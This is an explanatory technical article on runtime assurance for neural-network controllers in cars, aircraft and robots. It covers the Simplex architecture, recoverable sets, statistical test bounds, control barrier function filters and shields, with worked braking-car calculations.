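# Runtime assurance for learned controllers: combining compositional proofs with statistical guarantees

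## Learned controllers, runtime safety layers, and two kinds of evidence

Runtime assurance is a method for building control systems around a component that nobody can fully verify in advance. A trusted layer monitors the component during operation and overrides it when necessary to keep the system safe. The component may be a human pilot or a complicated conventional program, but increasingly it is a learned controller. A learned controller, usually a neural network, is trained from data to choose or propose the actions of a machine such as a car or an aircraft.

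Safety arguments for these systems use two kinds of evidence, proofs and test results. Engineers can model brakes, wings and simple software with equations and prove theorems about those models. They have no such equations for a network that classifies camera images, so they test it and draw statistical conclusions. A proof holds for every case its model covers, while a test result holds with some probability under conditions like those of the test. Most of the difficulty is in combining the two without claiming more than either supports.

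### The closed loop

*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) uses an automatic emergency braking system as its example. A camera photographs the road ahead, and a neural network classifies the traffic light in the image. A braking controller uses this label, the car's speed and its distance from obstacles to regulate acceleration and braking. The car slows or drives on, and the cycle repeats with a new photograph from its new position.

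The controller, sensors, physical system and environment act on one another over time, an arrangement engineers call a closed loop. In the braking example only the perception is learned, but in other designs a single network converts the image directly into a steering command. Whatever the network's role, engineers often treat it as a black box, a component they can run and observe but whose inner workings they do not analyse.

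Safety is a property of the whole control loop. One misread camera frame does no harm if the next thirty are read correctly and the car still has room to stop. But a small error can grow if it moves the car to where the camera takes images unlike those in the training data. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) therefore define a state as safe if the closed-loop system, started from that state, satisfies every safety constraint for all later time.

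### Why a proof over all inputs is out of reach

The most direct remedy would be a proof about the network itself. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), formal verification shows that the network behaves correctly for every input in a region, whereas a test checks only one input. For images, that region is enormous. Păsăreanu and colleagues put the number of possible 1,000 by 600 pixel colour images at 256 to the power of 1,800,000, which has more than four million digits.

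A proof can cover many inputs at once, but the size of the network then becomes the obstacle. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Once the on-off pattern of the units is fixed, the network is a linear function and easy to analyse, but n units can have up to 2^n patterns. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case. Theorists are still working out which networks are this hard to verify, and *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) concerns how narrow a network can be while verification stays intractable.

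Typical verification problems are easier than the worst case, and the tools have improved a great deal. Katz and colleagues tested their tool on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU units and takes five numbers as input, including the distance and bearing of the other aircraft. Their checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 questions about these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question.

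Image networks are harder to verify. In a larger trial that Ladner and colleagues describe, a leading tool attempted 60,000 checks on networks that classify pictures of at most 64 pixels on a side. After 1,000 seconds per check, it had no answer for 2,994 of them, including 14 percent of the checks on one network. The checks were also narrow, since each tested only local robustness, which means that the network assigns a picture's known label to every picture within a small distance of it. Another set of questions in the competition concerned a camera that moves by, for instance, a hundredth of a millimetre. The best tools settled 99 percent of that set, but a robot's camera moves by metres. The questions about the competition's largest network, which has 138 million parameters, also concern small changes to given images.

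Faster tools would not solve the problem of specifying what a correct answer is. For ACAS Xu, an engineer can state as inequalities on the five inputs that an intruder is close and on a collision course, and require that the network never report "clear of conflict" in that case. Nobody has a comparable formula for which images, each an array of 1.8 million numbers, show a red light. An engineer who had one could use it as the classifier and skip the training. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) notes that for neural networks it "may appear unclear what correctness means". Local robustness is popular partly because it avoids this problem, requiring only that the network give a known picture's label to pictures very close to it. It does not specify what the network should do with a picture that resembles nothing in the collection.

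Networks are also sensitive to small changes in their inputs. Noise too faint for the human eye can change the label a network gives an image, and Păsăreanu and colleagues worry that the network in their braking system could classify a slightly perturbed picture of a red light as green. Engineers can often argue that a conventional controller that responds correctly to one input will respond nearly correctly to similar inputs, but they can't assume this of a neural network without proving it for the inputs in question. Toolmakers have responded by adding statistics to their proofs. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier with a second mode for networks that exact analysis can't handle. This mode samples inputs and returns a probabilistic guarantee, using conformal prediction, a technique for setting thresholds with a stated error rate.

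### A controller that proposes, a monitor that decides, a fallback that takes over

Runtime assurance leaves the network unproved and relies on proofs about the components around it. In the common pattern, the learned controller proposes a command, and a monitor examines the command and the state of the system to decide whether a condition needed for safety still holds. If it does, the command passes through unchanged; otherwise, a fallback controller simple enough for engineers to verify takes over. In a variant, a filter changes the unsafe command to a nearby safe one and leaves the learned controller in charge. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the principle in terms of authority, with the learned controller allowed to act on the physical system only under conditions that the monitor checks.

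Runtime assurance, as *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) defines it, needs a backup and a condition for switching to it, so an alarm alone does not qualify. Hobbs and colleagues recount an incident that shows why, with a human in place of the learned controller. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. A cockpit warning sounded and the instructor shouted over the radio, to no effect. The aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

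The monitor's condition has to account for what can happen next. A car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but no controller can prevent a crash. If the brakes can decelerate the car at a rate of at most a, and the wall is at distance d, the car can stop in time only if its speed v satisfies v² ≤ 2ad. The states that satisfy this inequality form the recoverable set of the braking manoeuvre, from which the fallback controller can still keep the system safe. The Simplex architecture, an early and influential version of the pattern, switches to the fallback before the system leaves this set.

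Engineers want the safety argument to rest on the monitor and the fallback because developers retrain networks often, and a certification process that starts over with each new version cannot keep up. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, call this aim "separation". The safety case attaches to the gate, so developers can replace whatever produces the proposals without repeating the argument. Hobbs and colleagues note that the trusted layer is usually easier to verify than the controller it guards, since it ignores comfort, speed and every other performance goal. It also does not become harder to verify as the learned controller grows.

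Separation depends on conditions that are easy to violate. Wan and colleagues state one as a no-bypass rule, under which the learned component can reach the motors or control surfaces only through the gate. Another concerns where the monitor gets its information. If the car's monitor takes its distance from the wall from the same camera network whose commands it checks, a single perception error misleads both. *Towards Safe World Models* recommends that layers use partially independent evidence for this reason. When the monitor relies on the network, the network belongs to the trusted layer, even if the diagram places it outside, and retraining it requires new evidence.

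Hobbs and colleagues also warn that runtime assurance does not replace having some confidence in the primary controller. The safety guarantee they describe applies to any primary controller, but it is proved for a model of the machine and no longer holds where the real machine deviates significantly from that model. A controller that constantly pushes the system to the edge of the recoverable set will encounter those deviations sooner than a good one. A bad controller would also leave the fallback in control most of the time, with the machine parked or circling.

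### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Engineers divide a system with a monitor, a fallback, a vehicle and a network into parts to prove something about it. In compositional verification, they prove a property of the whole system from separately established contracts of its parts. A contract states that if a component's assumption holds, its guarantee holds. Păsăreanu and colleagues give the simplest rule for combining contracts. Let M₁ and M₂ be two components, P the safety property and A an assumption.

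- M₁ satisfies P whenever A holds.
- M₂ satisfies A.
- Therefore M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P.

In the braking example, P requires the car to stop within three seconds whenever the traffic light is red. (A full version would also include the distance to the light.) M₁ is the braking controller together with the vehicle, and M₂ is the network. A is the assumption that the network reports red whenever the light is red. The first premise now involves only software and mechanics, so standard tools can check it without any images, and all the difficulty is in the second premise.

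Păsăreanu and colleagues propose to prove the second premise region by region. They group nearby training inputs that share a label, then ask a verifier to prove that the network gives that label throughout the surrounding region. On ACAS Xu they obtained 177 regions. The verifier ruled out every wrong label in 125 of them and only particular wrong labels in the other 52. The resulting contract is conditional because it assumes that the input lies inside a proved region. They therefore call for guards that check this assumption during operation and trigger a fail-safe action when an input falls outside the regions.

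The rule is sound, but someone has to find an A that is weak enough for M₂ to satisfy and strong enough for M₁ to use, which Păsăreanu and colleagues describe as typically a difficult manual process. In a closed loop, the assumptions can also be circular. For example, the network may work only while the car stays in its lane, which may itself depend on the network working. Rules for such circular contracts exist, but they need an induction, for instance over time, in which each component relies only on what the other has delivered up to that moment.

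### What a test record supports

When engineers cannot prove A, they can test it, but the conclusion about the system is then statistical too. Once they have proved the first premise, the car can violate P only in runs where A fails, so an upper bound on how often A fails is also an upper bound on how often the system violates P.

Such a bound involves two probabilities that are easy to confuse. The violation probability, p, is the probability that one run of the system, such as the next drive, breaks the safety requirement. Finite testing cannot determine p exactly, and a lucky series of tests can make a bad system look good. Confidence is the probability, over the random draw of test data, that a bound computed from the data is correct.

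The case without any failures needs only a line of algebra. If the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. Let δ be the risk of error that the engineers accept. For every p above 1 − δ^(1/n), the chance of a clean record is less than δ. Engineers who see n clean runs can therefore declare

p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n)

with confidence 1 − δ. For large n the right-hand side is about ln(1/δ)/n. To claim a violation probability of at most 0.001 with 99.9 percent confidence, they set δ = 0.001, and since ln(1000) is about 6.9 they need about 6,900 clean runs (6,905 by the exact formula). Suppose a thousand teams each tested a car whose true violation probability was slightly above 0.001. About one team would see 6,905 clean runs and publish a false bound.

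Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra runs than tightening the bound. At 95 percent confidence, about 3,000 runs are enough for the same bound of 0.001. A bound of 0.0001 at 99.9 percent confidence takes about 69,000 runs. Aviation's limit for the most serious failures is one in a billion flight hours, which is far beyond what any test campaign of this kind could establish.

If some runs fail, engineers can use the Clopper-Pearson interval. Its one-sided upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of seeing no more failures than the tests produced equals δ. With no failures, this is the formula above. One failure in 6,905 runs raises the bound from 0.001 to about 0.0013, and getting back to 0.001 would take about 9,230 runs in total with only that one failure. If the engineers repair or retrain the controller, they can't count the earlier clean runs, because the new controller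 is a different system. A proof about the fallback still holds after the network changes.

Most systems can fail in several ways, and engineers combine the probabilities with the union bound. Under this bound, the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, even if the events are not independent. If one measured assumption fails in at most 0.001 of runs and another in at most 0.002, at least one of them fails in at most 0.003 of runs. Confidences combine in the same way, so two bounds that each hold with 99.9 percent confidence both hold with at least 99.8 percent confidence. Wan and colleagues apply the union bound over time. They sum the bounds on the probability that the gate would admit an unsafe command at each decision in a run, then add a term for the residual risk in the design-time proof. Such sums grow quickly. If a network errs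 on at most 0.001 of frames and processes ten frames a second, the bound on the probability of at least one error reaches 0.1 after ten seconds.

All of these calculations except the union bound assume independent draws from one fixed distribution. Successive frames of a video share the weather, the road and the camera, so 6,905 frames from one drive provide much less evidence than 6,905 independent tests. The fixed distribution is the harder condition to meet. If one test drive in a hundred takes place in fog, and the car fails in a tenth of foggy drives but never in clear air, its violation probability over the test conditions is 0.001. In a month of constant fog it is 0.1. The earlier bound still holds, but only for the test conditions. This difference between the conditions in which engineers collected their data and those the system meets in operation is called distribution shift, and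 more test runs under the old conditions do not correct it.

For the braking system, engineers could prove that the car stops within three seconds of a red label and measure how often the network misses a red light. They would still have to assume that the equations for the brakes fit the real car on a wet road and that future drives resemble the test drives. The same division applies to every system that combines a learned component with a trusted layer, so we can ask of each one what its builders have proved, what they have measured, and what they assume.

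## Simplex: switching to a trusted controller while recovery is still possible

The Simplex architecture began as a way to test a better but more complicated controller on a running machine without putting the machine at risk. Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan described it in 1998 for such online upgrades, and Sha's article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) made the general case for guarding a complicated controller with a simple one. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) traces the design to "analytic redundancy", in which two controllers share the same interfaces but differ in specification and implementation. Running two copies of one program protects against a hardware fault but not against a design error, since both copies contain it.

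A neural network can replace the new software without any change to the scheme. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* still proposes Simplex as the runtime layer for vehicles and robots that use large pretrained models.

### The recoverable set and the one-step check

The guarantee depends on the recoverable set. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, define it by two conditions. A set R of states is recoverable if

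- R contains no unsafe state, and
- from every state in R, one step under the fallback controller leads to a state that is also in R.

At each decision, the monitor uses a model of the system to predict the state at the end of the next interval under the proposed command. If the predicted state lies in R, the command goes through. Otherwise the fallback controller acts for that interval.

A short induction proves that this is safe. Suppose the system is in R. If the command goes through, the next state is in R because the monitor checked it. If the fallback acts, the next state is in R by the second condition. A system that starts in R therefore never leaves it, whatever the learned controller proposes. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) requires the monitor to switch if the next state would lie outside the recoverable set. The monitor may also switch at other times, so engineers who can't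 find the whole recoverable set can use a smaller one that satisfies both conditions.

Checking only that the predicted next state is free of collisions can make the system switch too late. Miller and colleagues give a counterexample with three states. The untrusted controller leads from the first state to the second, which is safe in itself, but from there both controllers lead to the third, which is a crash. Looking two steps ahead would solve this case, but the same problem can occur with a longer path.

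### A braking car

Take a car that drives towards a wall at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². The monitor decides every 0.1 s, and the fallback controller simply brakes as hard as it can. By the stopping condition v² ≤ 2ad, a state is recoverable if the gap to the wall is at least v²/10, which at 10 m/s is 10 m. The learned controller now proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². In one interval the car would cover

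10 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 1.01 m

and reach 10.2 m/s, from which it needs 10.2²/10 = 10.40 m to stop. The monitor can accept the proposal only if the gap is at least 1.01 + 10.2²/10 = 11.41 m.

Suppose the gap is 11 m. The car can still stop with a metre to spare, so a monitor that checked only the present state would let it accelerate. A tenth of a second later, the car is 9.99 m from the wall and needs 10.40 m to stop. Even with full braking from then on, it hits the wall at about 2 m/s. The one-step check rejects the acceleration but accepts coasting, which needs exactly 11 m.

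### When to hand control back

The safety proof allows the learned controller to resume control as soon as one of its proposals passes the check, because the induction covers each step separately. But a system near the boundary of R could then switch back and forth many times a second. Alternating between two controllers can also make a system unstable even if each controller would keep it stable alone. Designers therefore set stricter conditions for returning control to the learned controller than for taking it away.

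In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) return control of a small racing car to the untrusted controller only after it has behaved safely for 30 control periods, or 1.5 seconds. *Neural Simplex Architecture* also stores a training sample whenever the network proposes an unrecoverable action. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the network, which leaves the safety proof intact.

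### Functions found before deployment

Finding R took one line of algebra for the braking car, but for most machines engineers have to search for a function of the state that proves a set of states is recoverable. A Lyapunov function V is an energy-like quantity that decreases over time under the fallback controller. A system that starts where V is at most some constant c therefore stays there under the fallback, and this set of states is recoverable if none of them is unsafe. A barrier function meets a weaker requirement, since it only has to keep its sign under the fallback. For the braking car, h = gap − v²/10 is a barrier function that stays constant during full braking and is non-negative in exactly the recoverable states.

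Engineers do this work offline, so the check during operation takes only a few multiplications. The difficult part is finding the function. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) note that if the dynamics and the constraints are linear, solving a linear matrix inequality, a standard kind of optimisation problem, yields both a fallback controller and a switching rule. They know of no direct method for nonlinear systems.

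Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, used a Lyapunov function to guard a neural network that balances a Furuta pendulum, a rod standing upright at the end of a motor-driven arm. The state x is two angles and their rates of change. The recoverable set is an ellipsoid, xᵀPx < 1, with the matrix P chosen to make it as large as possible. Computing xᵀPx took less than 0.4 microseconds. After a strong push, the network drove the pendulum towards a fall, and the monitor switched to a conventional linear controller. The network regained control once xᵀPx fell below 0.1.

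The pendulum's guarantee is weaker than the theory allows. Nesti and colleagues sampled the boundary of the ellipsoid while varying the model's parameters by 5 percent and found that the fallback could recover every sampled state, but they say that sampling gives no absolute guarantee. They also checked the present state instead of the predicted one, because the control loop left little time. They argue that the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true recoverable set and report that skipping the prediction never caused a failure in their experiments. This may be a sensible engineering choice, but it replaces a step of the proof with a test result.

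Nesti and colleagues' second machine, a rover in a 20-metre corridor, has no Lyapunov function. Its monitor uses distances from a laser scanner to define three zones. The outer two limit the speed to 1.5 and 1 m/s, and the innermost triggers a stop that a human must acknowledge. They set the limits by experiment because the wheels slipped on the floor, and validated the frontal zones by driving at a wall at about 3 m/s. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the stop came within the scanner's 100-millisecond period. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the zones slowed the rover and it completed the course.

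The side zones are small because larger ones would have stopped the rover constantly in a corridor two metres wide. Part of the argument for keeping them small is that the network can't command more than 1 m/s. This makes the side zones depend on the untrusted component, and the simulated attack removed that limit. A single successful run under attack is encouraging but limited evidence.

### Reachability computed during operation

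Musau and colleagues run the computation on the vehicle. They test it on a one-tenth-scale racing car with several controllers, including a neural network trained to imitate another controller. Twenty times a second, the monitor computes a series of boxes that contain every state the car could reach if it held the proposed command for a fixed time, given bounded errors in the measurements and the model. It does the same for other cars, based on the assumption that they keep their speed and direction. If the car's boxes touch a wall, an obstacle or another car's boxes, the fallback takes over.

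The boxes may be too large but never too small. The program first computes them with a coarse time step, then keeps halving the step and recomputing while time remains, which tightens the boxes and reduces false alarms. Each pass takes about twice as long as the one before, so the program can estimate whether it has time for another. It runs on ordinary Linux, and Musau and colleagues accept that it will occasionally miss a deadline.

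Nobody has to analyse the driving controller in advance. However, the check only detects collisions within the chosen time, not whether the car can still recover at the end of it. Suppose the braking car's monitor looked one second ahead. At 10 m/s and accelerating, the car would cover 11 m, so the monitor would accept the proposal at a gap of 11.2 m, although the car needs 11.41 m. In two seconds the car would cover 24 m, so a monitor looking that far ahead would reject the same proposal at a gap of 20 m, which is ample. At 30 m/s even two seconds is too short, because the car would cover 64 m in that time and needs about 94 m. Miller and colleagues raise this objection to online reachability and cite earlier work by Musau's group as an example. They propose testing the predicted states against the recoverable set, which requires computing that set.

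### Black-box Simplex: checking a recovery plan

Mehmood and colleagues check each plan the fallback produces instead of computing the set. They treat the fallback as a second black box, a planner that may itself be a neural network. Each step of their architecture works as follows.

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback planner builds a recovery plan, a list of commands that begins with the proposed one.
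3. The monitor simulates the plan on a model of the system. It accepts the plan only if every state is safe, including all those after the end of the list, when the system repeats the last command forever.
4. If the monitor accepts the plan, it stores it and the system carries out the first command. If the monitor rejects the plan or runs out of time, the system carries out the next command of the plan already in storage.

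For the braking car, a plan might be to accelerate for 0.1 s and then brake to a standstill. If the gap to the wall is 11.6 m, the simulated car stops 19 cm short of it, so the monitor accepts the plan. At the next step the gap is 10.59 m, but accelerating for another 0.1 s and then braking would take 11.85 m. The monitor rejects this new plan, and the car follows the stored one and brakes, which takes 10.40 m.

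The proof is again by induction. The stored plan is always safe from the current state, because the rest of a safe plan remains safe after its first command, and the monitor replaces the plan only with one that has passed its check. A poor planner makes the monitor reject more proposals but cannot make the system unsafe. The theorem requires an accurate model, a correct checker and a safe initial plan.

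Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in two simulation studies. In the first, twelve robots crossed a circle to reach the opposite side, and the monitor rejected proposals ten times. All twelve arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, above the minimum separation of 1.7. In the second, groups of F-16s flew towards one another, and the fallback planner used neural networks derived from the ACAS Xu collision avoidance system. These networks were designed for encounters between two aircraft. When they were used alone with three, two aircraft came within 175 feet of each other. With the plan check and a minimum separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet.

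The check also disturbed the aircraft's direct routes much less, because it let them fly closer together. With four aircraft, the networks alone kept them at least 5,342 feet apart, while the checked version let them come as close as 1,600 feet. Fifteen aircraft, a system with 240 state variables, came no closer than 1,500.5 feet. That is six inches above the 1,500-foot limit, a margin that is enough only because the monitor's model and the simulated aircraft were identical.

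Computing time may also be a constraint. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so one processor handling fifteen aircraft could simulate about seven seconds of flight for each in a two-second decision interval. Longer plans would need faster code or more processors. If a check did not finish in time, the aircraft would follow the stored plan and stay safe but make less progress.

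### Learning when to switch

A monitor based on the recoverable set can keep a system safe but block an untrusted controller that would never have caused an accident. Miller and colleagues describe a system with a state from which the fallback would crash but the untrusted controller always returns safely to the start. The monitor has to forbid that state, so the fallback stays in control forever.

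They therefore use reinforcement learning to find a switching rule. The rule receives a reward of 1 for each step under the untrusted controller and a large penalty for an unsafe state. Rewards and penalties are discounted by a factor γ per step, so the total reward in a run is at most r/(1 − γ), where r is the largest reward for one step. They set the penalty to r/(γⁿ(1 − γ)), where n is the number of states. In a deterministic system, a fixed rule that ever leads to an unsafe state does so in fewer than n steps, when the discounted penalty still exceeds the maximum total reward. If a safe rule exists, the highest-scoring rule must therefore be safe.

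The theorem applies only to the rule with exactly the highest score, and training is not guaranteed to find it. The formula is also impractical for large systems: with γ = 0.995 and a million states, the penalty would have more than 2,000 digits. Miller and colleagues replaced n, the number of states, with the length of a training episode. For 400 steps, this gives a penalty of about 1,500. They then tested the trained networks and chose the best performer among those that had been safe. In one scenario, they got a safe rule only with a network twice as wide.

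They compared the learned rule with online reachability in five simulated scenarios. The table gives the share of time each method left the untrusted controller in charge.

| Scenario | Learned rule | Reachability |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 65.3% | 19.5% |
| Vehicle following a leader | 56.6% | 7.4% |
| The same with an obstacle | 52.5% | 77.9% |
| Aircraft among obstacles | 89.0% | 48.1% |
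| Four aircraft following a leader | 46.8% | 53.8% |

The learned rule used the untrusted controller more than reachability did in three scenarios and less in two. It took 3 to 6 milliseconds per decision, while reachability took up to 876 milliseconds with four followers. Neither method violated safety in 100 randomised runs of any scenario. With 95 percent confidence, 100 runs without a violation support a violation probability of at most about 3 percent per scenario. The safety evidence for the trained networks comes from these tests, and it no longer applies if engineers retrain the switch.

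### Several fallback controllers

A system can also blend its controllers' commands. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* describes the ordinary switch as a weighted sum of two commands in which the weights jump from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1, and proposes using intermediate weights. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, rejected blending because the two commands can cancel each other out, which makes safety hard to prove. They also rejected filters. Their design still switches abruptly, but it has several fallback controllers to choose from.

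Their robot has to stay within 1 m of a path. They prepared two versions of a standard path-following controller as fallbacks, a slower one that can recover from more states and a faster one that returns to the path sooner. For each, they computed recoverable sets offline for narrow ranges of path curvature, which took about 100 minutes per controller. During operation, the monitor intersects the sets for the curvatures ahead and accepts a proposal if at least one of the fallback controllers could recover from the predicted state. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most, within a 50-millisecond control period.

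To test the monitor, Jäger and colleagues reversed the main controller's steering commands. They did this in a simulation that used the same equations as the proofs, in a more realistic simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise, and on the real robot. The monitor predicted the state between 1 and 15 control periods ahead. The table gives the largest deviation from the path across all fallback configurations in each set of tests. The last two columns use the circular tracks.

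| Periods predicted | Same equations as the proofs | Realistic simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 m | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 5 | – | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 10 | – | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 | – | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

In 4,000 runs with matching equations, predicting one period ahead kept the robot within its limit, consistent with the theory. On the real robot, the same setting failed with every configuration. The equations leave out wheel slip and motor delay, and predicting further ahead compensates by making the monitor switch earlier. Jäger and colleagues found by trial how far ahead to predict, and they propose replacing this tuning by adding the missing physics to the offline proofs.

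A neural network trained on recordings of a human driver then steered the robot along an urban track. The monitor looked 12 periods ahead, a setting the circular tests had not covered. Over three runs, the robot stayed within 0.42 m of the path, with about one brief intervention per run. These runs show that the system works, but they are weak evidence of how often it fails, because three runs without a violation are compatible with a violation probability of up to 63 percent per run at 95 percent confidence.

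### The model, the state and the fallback

Critics object that Simplex shifts the problem of ensuring safety to getting a good model, a known state and a safe fallback. Mehmood and colleagues reply, correctly, that conventional control theory needs an accurate model too, but an inaccurate model can still cause a crash. If the monitor assumes braking at 5 m/s² and the tyres deliver only 4 m/s² on a wet road, a car that the monitor allows to accelerate 11.5 m from the wall will hit it at about 4.5 m/s.

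It is better to prove safety for a range of models. Musau and colleagues replace the single predicted motion with the set of all motions that bounded disturbances could produce. A monitor that allows for braking as weak as 4 m/s² requires 14.0 m instead of 11.41 m, and the guarantee also covers the wet road. The drawback is that the monitor intervenes earlier, and someone still has to justify the bound, usually by measurement.

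Uncertainty about the state is handled the same way. If the gap is measured only to within 0.5 m and the speed to within 0.2 m/s, the monitor has to use the worst case and require a gap of 12.35 m. Mehmood and colleagues computed such sets for seven robots with uncertain positions and velocities in about 1.5 milliseconds. The method requires a limit on the error, which is easier to justify for the pendulum's angle encoders or the rover's laser scanner than for a neural network that estimates distance from camera images.

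Black-box Simplex doesn't require proving the fallback safe in advance, but it still needs a safe state that the system can reach and stay in. A car can stop and an aircraft can circle, but an upright pendulum has no such resting state and will soon fall if it follows a fixed list of commands. For such systems, Mehmood and colleagues suggest plans that end in a region where a simple feedback controller is provably stable. This again requires an offline proof, but only for a small region around the equilibrium.

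## Filters that correct a command instead of replacing the controller

Simplex replaces an unsafe command completely, even when a small correction would be enough. A filter looks for the safe command closest to the one the learned controller proposed. Take the braking car again, driving at 10 m/s with 11 m to the wall and a proposal to accelerate at 2 m/s². Simplex rejects the proposal and brakes at 5 m/s². A filter works out which accelerations u would leave the car able to stop. After 0.1 s the gap is 10 − 0.005u and the speed is 10 + 0.1u, so the condition is

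(10 + 0.1u)²/10 ≤ 10 − 0.005u.

This simplifies to 0.205u + 0.001u² ≤ 0. Among the accelerations the car can produce, only zero and negative values satisfy it. Of these, 0 is closest to 2, so the filter lets the car coast.

The gentler response lasts for one interval. After coasting, the car is 10 m from the wall and needs all 10 m to stop, so the filter has to command full braking from then on. To avoid such late and abrupt corrections, engineers usually have the filter intervene earlier.

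### Control barrier functions

In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016), Ames, Xu and colleagues developed the standard way to correct a controller's commands, with cars as the intended application. A control barrier function h is non-negative in exactly the safe states. The barrier functions used with Simplex must keep their sign under one particular fallback controller, whereas a control barrier function requires only that in every safe state, at least one available command satisfies a condition on how fast h may fall.

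Suppose the state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where f describes what the system does without a command and g the effect of the command u. The condition is

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

The first term is the rate at which h changes under the command. The function α is strictly increasing with α(0) = 0, and is often chosen as α(h) = kh for a positive constant k. On the boundary of the safe set, where h = 0, the condition means h cannot decrease. Further inside, h can fall at a rate of at most kh, so it shrinks no faster than exponential decay and never becomes negative. If a disturbance has pushed the system out of the safe set, h is negative and must rise to satisfy the condition.

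At each step, the filter solves an optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² subject to the barrier condition for every h_i,

where u_des is the proposed command and each h_i represents one safety requirement. The conditions are linear in u and the objective is quadratic, which makes this a quadratic programme, a type of problem with fast standard solvers. Aerospace engineers call the result an active set invariance filter. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, planned a filter of this kind for a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network flies an unmanned wingman into formation with a piloted aircraft. The filter would prevent collisions and keep the wingman inside a permitted area, with a human safety pilot on board as a last resort.

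The braking car's barrier function, h = gap − v²/10, changes at the rate −v − vu/5. With α(h) = kh, the condition becomes

u ≤ 5(kh/v − 1).

At 10 m/s and with k = 2 per second, the filter starts to reduce the proposed acceleration at a gap of 17 m. It allows no acceleration at 15 m and requires braking at 4 m/s² at 11 m. With k = 10 per second, it doesn't change the proposal until 11.4 m and returns 0 m/s² at 11 m, as in the first calculation. For any k, the car has to brake fully at 10 m.

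With k = 20 the formula permits up to 5 m/s² at 11 m, so the filter would accept the original proposal and the car would hit the wall. The theorem assumes that the filter updates the command continuously, but this car holds each command for 0.1 s. The first calculation avoided this error because it checked the state at the end of the interval. *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance* (2024) describes a discrete-time version of the filter as useful when the filter has to run at a low rate.

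A filter that keeps a system in the safe set can also prevent it from reaching its target. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) starts from a controller that would reach its target from any state, and characterises the unwanted resting points, endless loops and unbounded paths that can occur once a filter corrects it. For instance, a robot whose target lies directly behind a round obstacle may drive up to the obstacle and stop there, even though each correction is the smallest possible.

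### Shields for systems with finitely many states

Barrier functions suit states and commands that vary continuously. For systems with finitely many states and actions, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) shows how to compute a shield, which blocks unsafe actions. The paper treats safety as a game in which the environment makes a move, such as a change in a sensor reading, and the system responds with an action. The system wins if it never enters an unsafe state.

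To solve the game, an algorithm starts with all the states that are not themselves unsafe. It then repeatedly deletes every state in which the environment has a move that leaves the system no action leading to a remaining state, until there is nothing left to delete. The remaining states form the winning region, and the system can stay safe if it starts in any of them. This region is at least as large as the recoverable set of any single fallback controller, because it includes every state from which some strategy can keep the system safe.

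Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre water tank. Up to one litre per second flows out, and one to two litres per second flow in while a valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time to limit wear. The game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add six litres and levels above 99 litres count as unsafe in the model. It also prevents the valve from closing until the tank holds at least 4 litres.

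A shield can give the learned controller a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the controller's chosen action and replace it only if it is unsafe. The second form also works with a network that has already been trained without the shield. The controller can submit several ranked actions, and the shield takes the first safe one.

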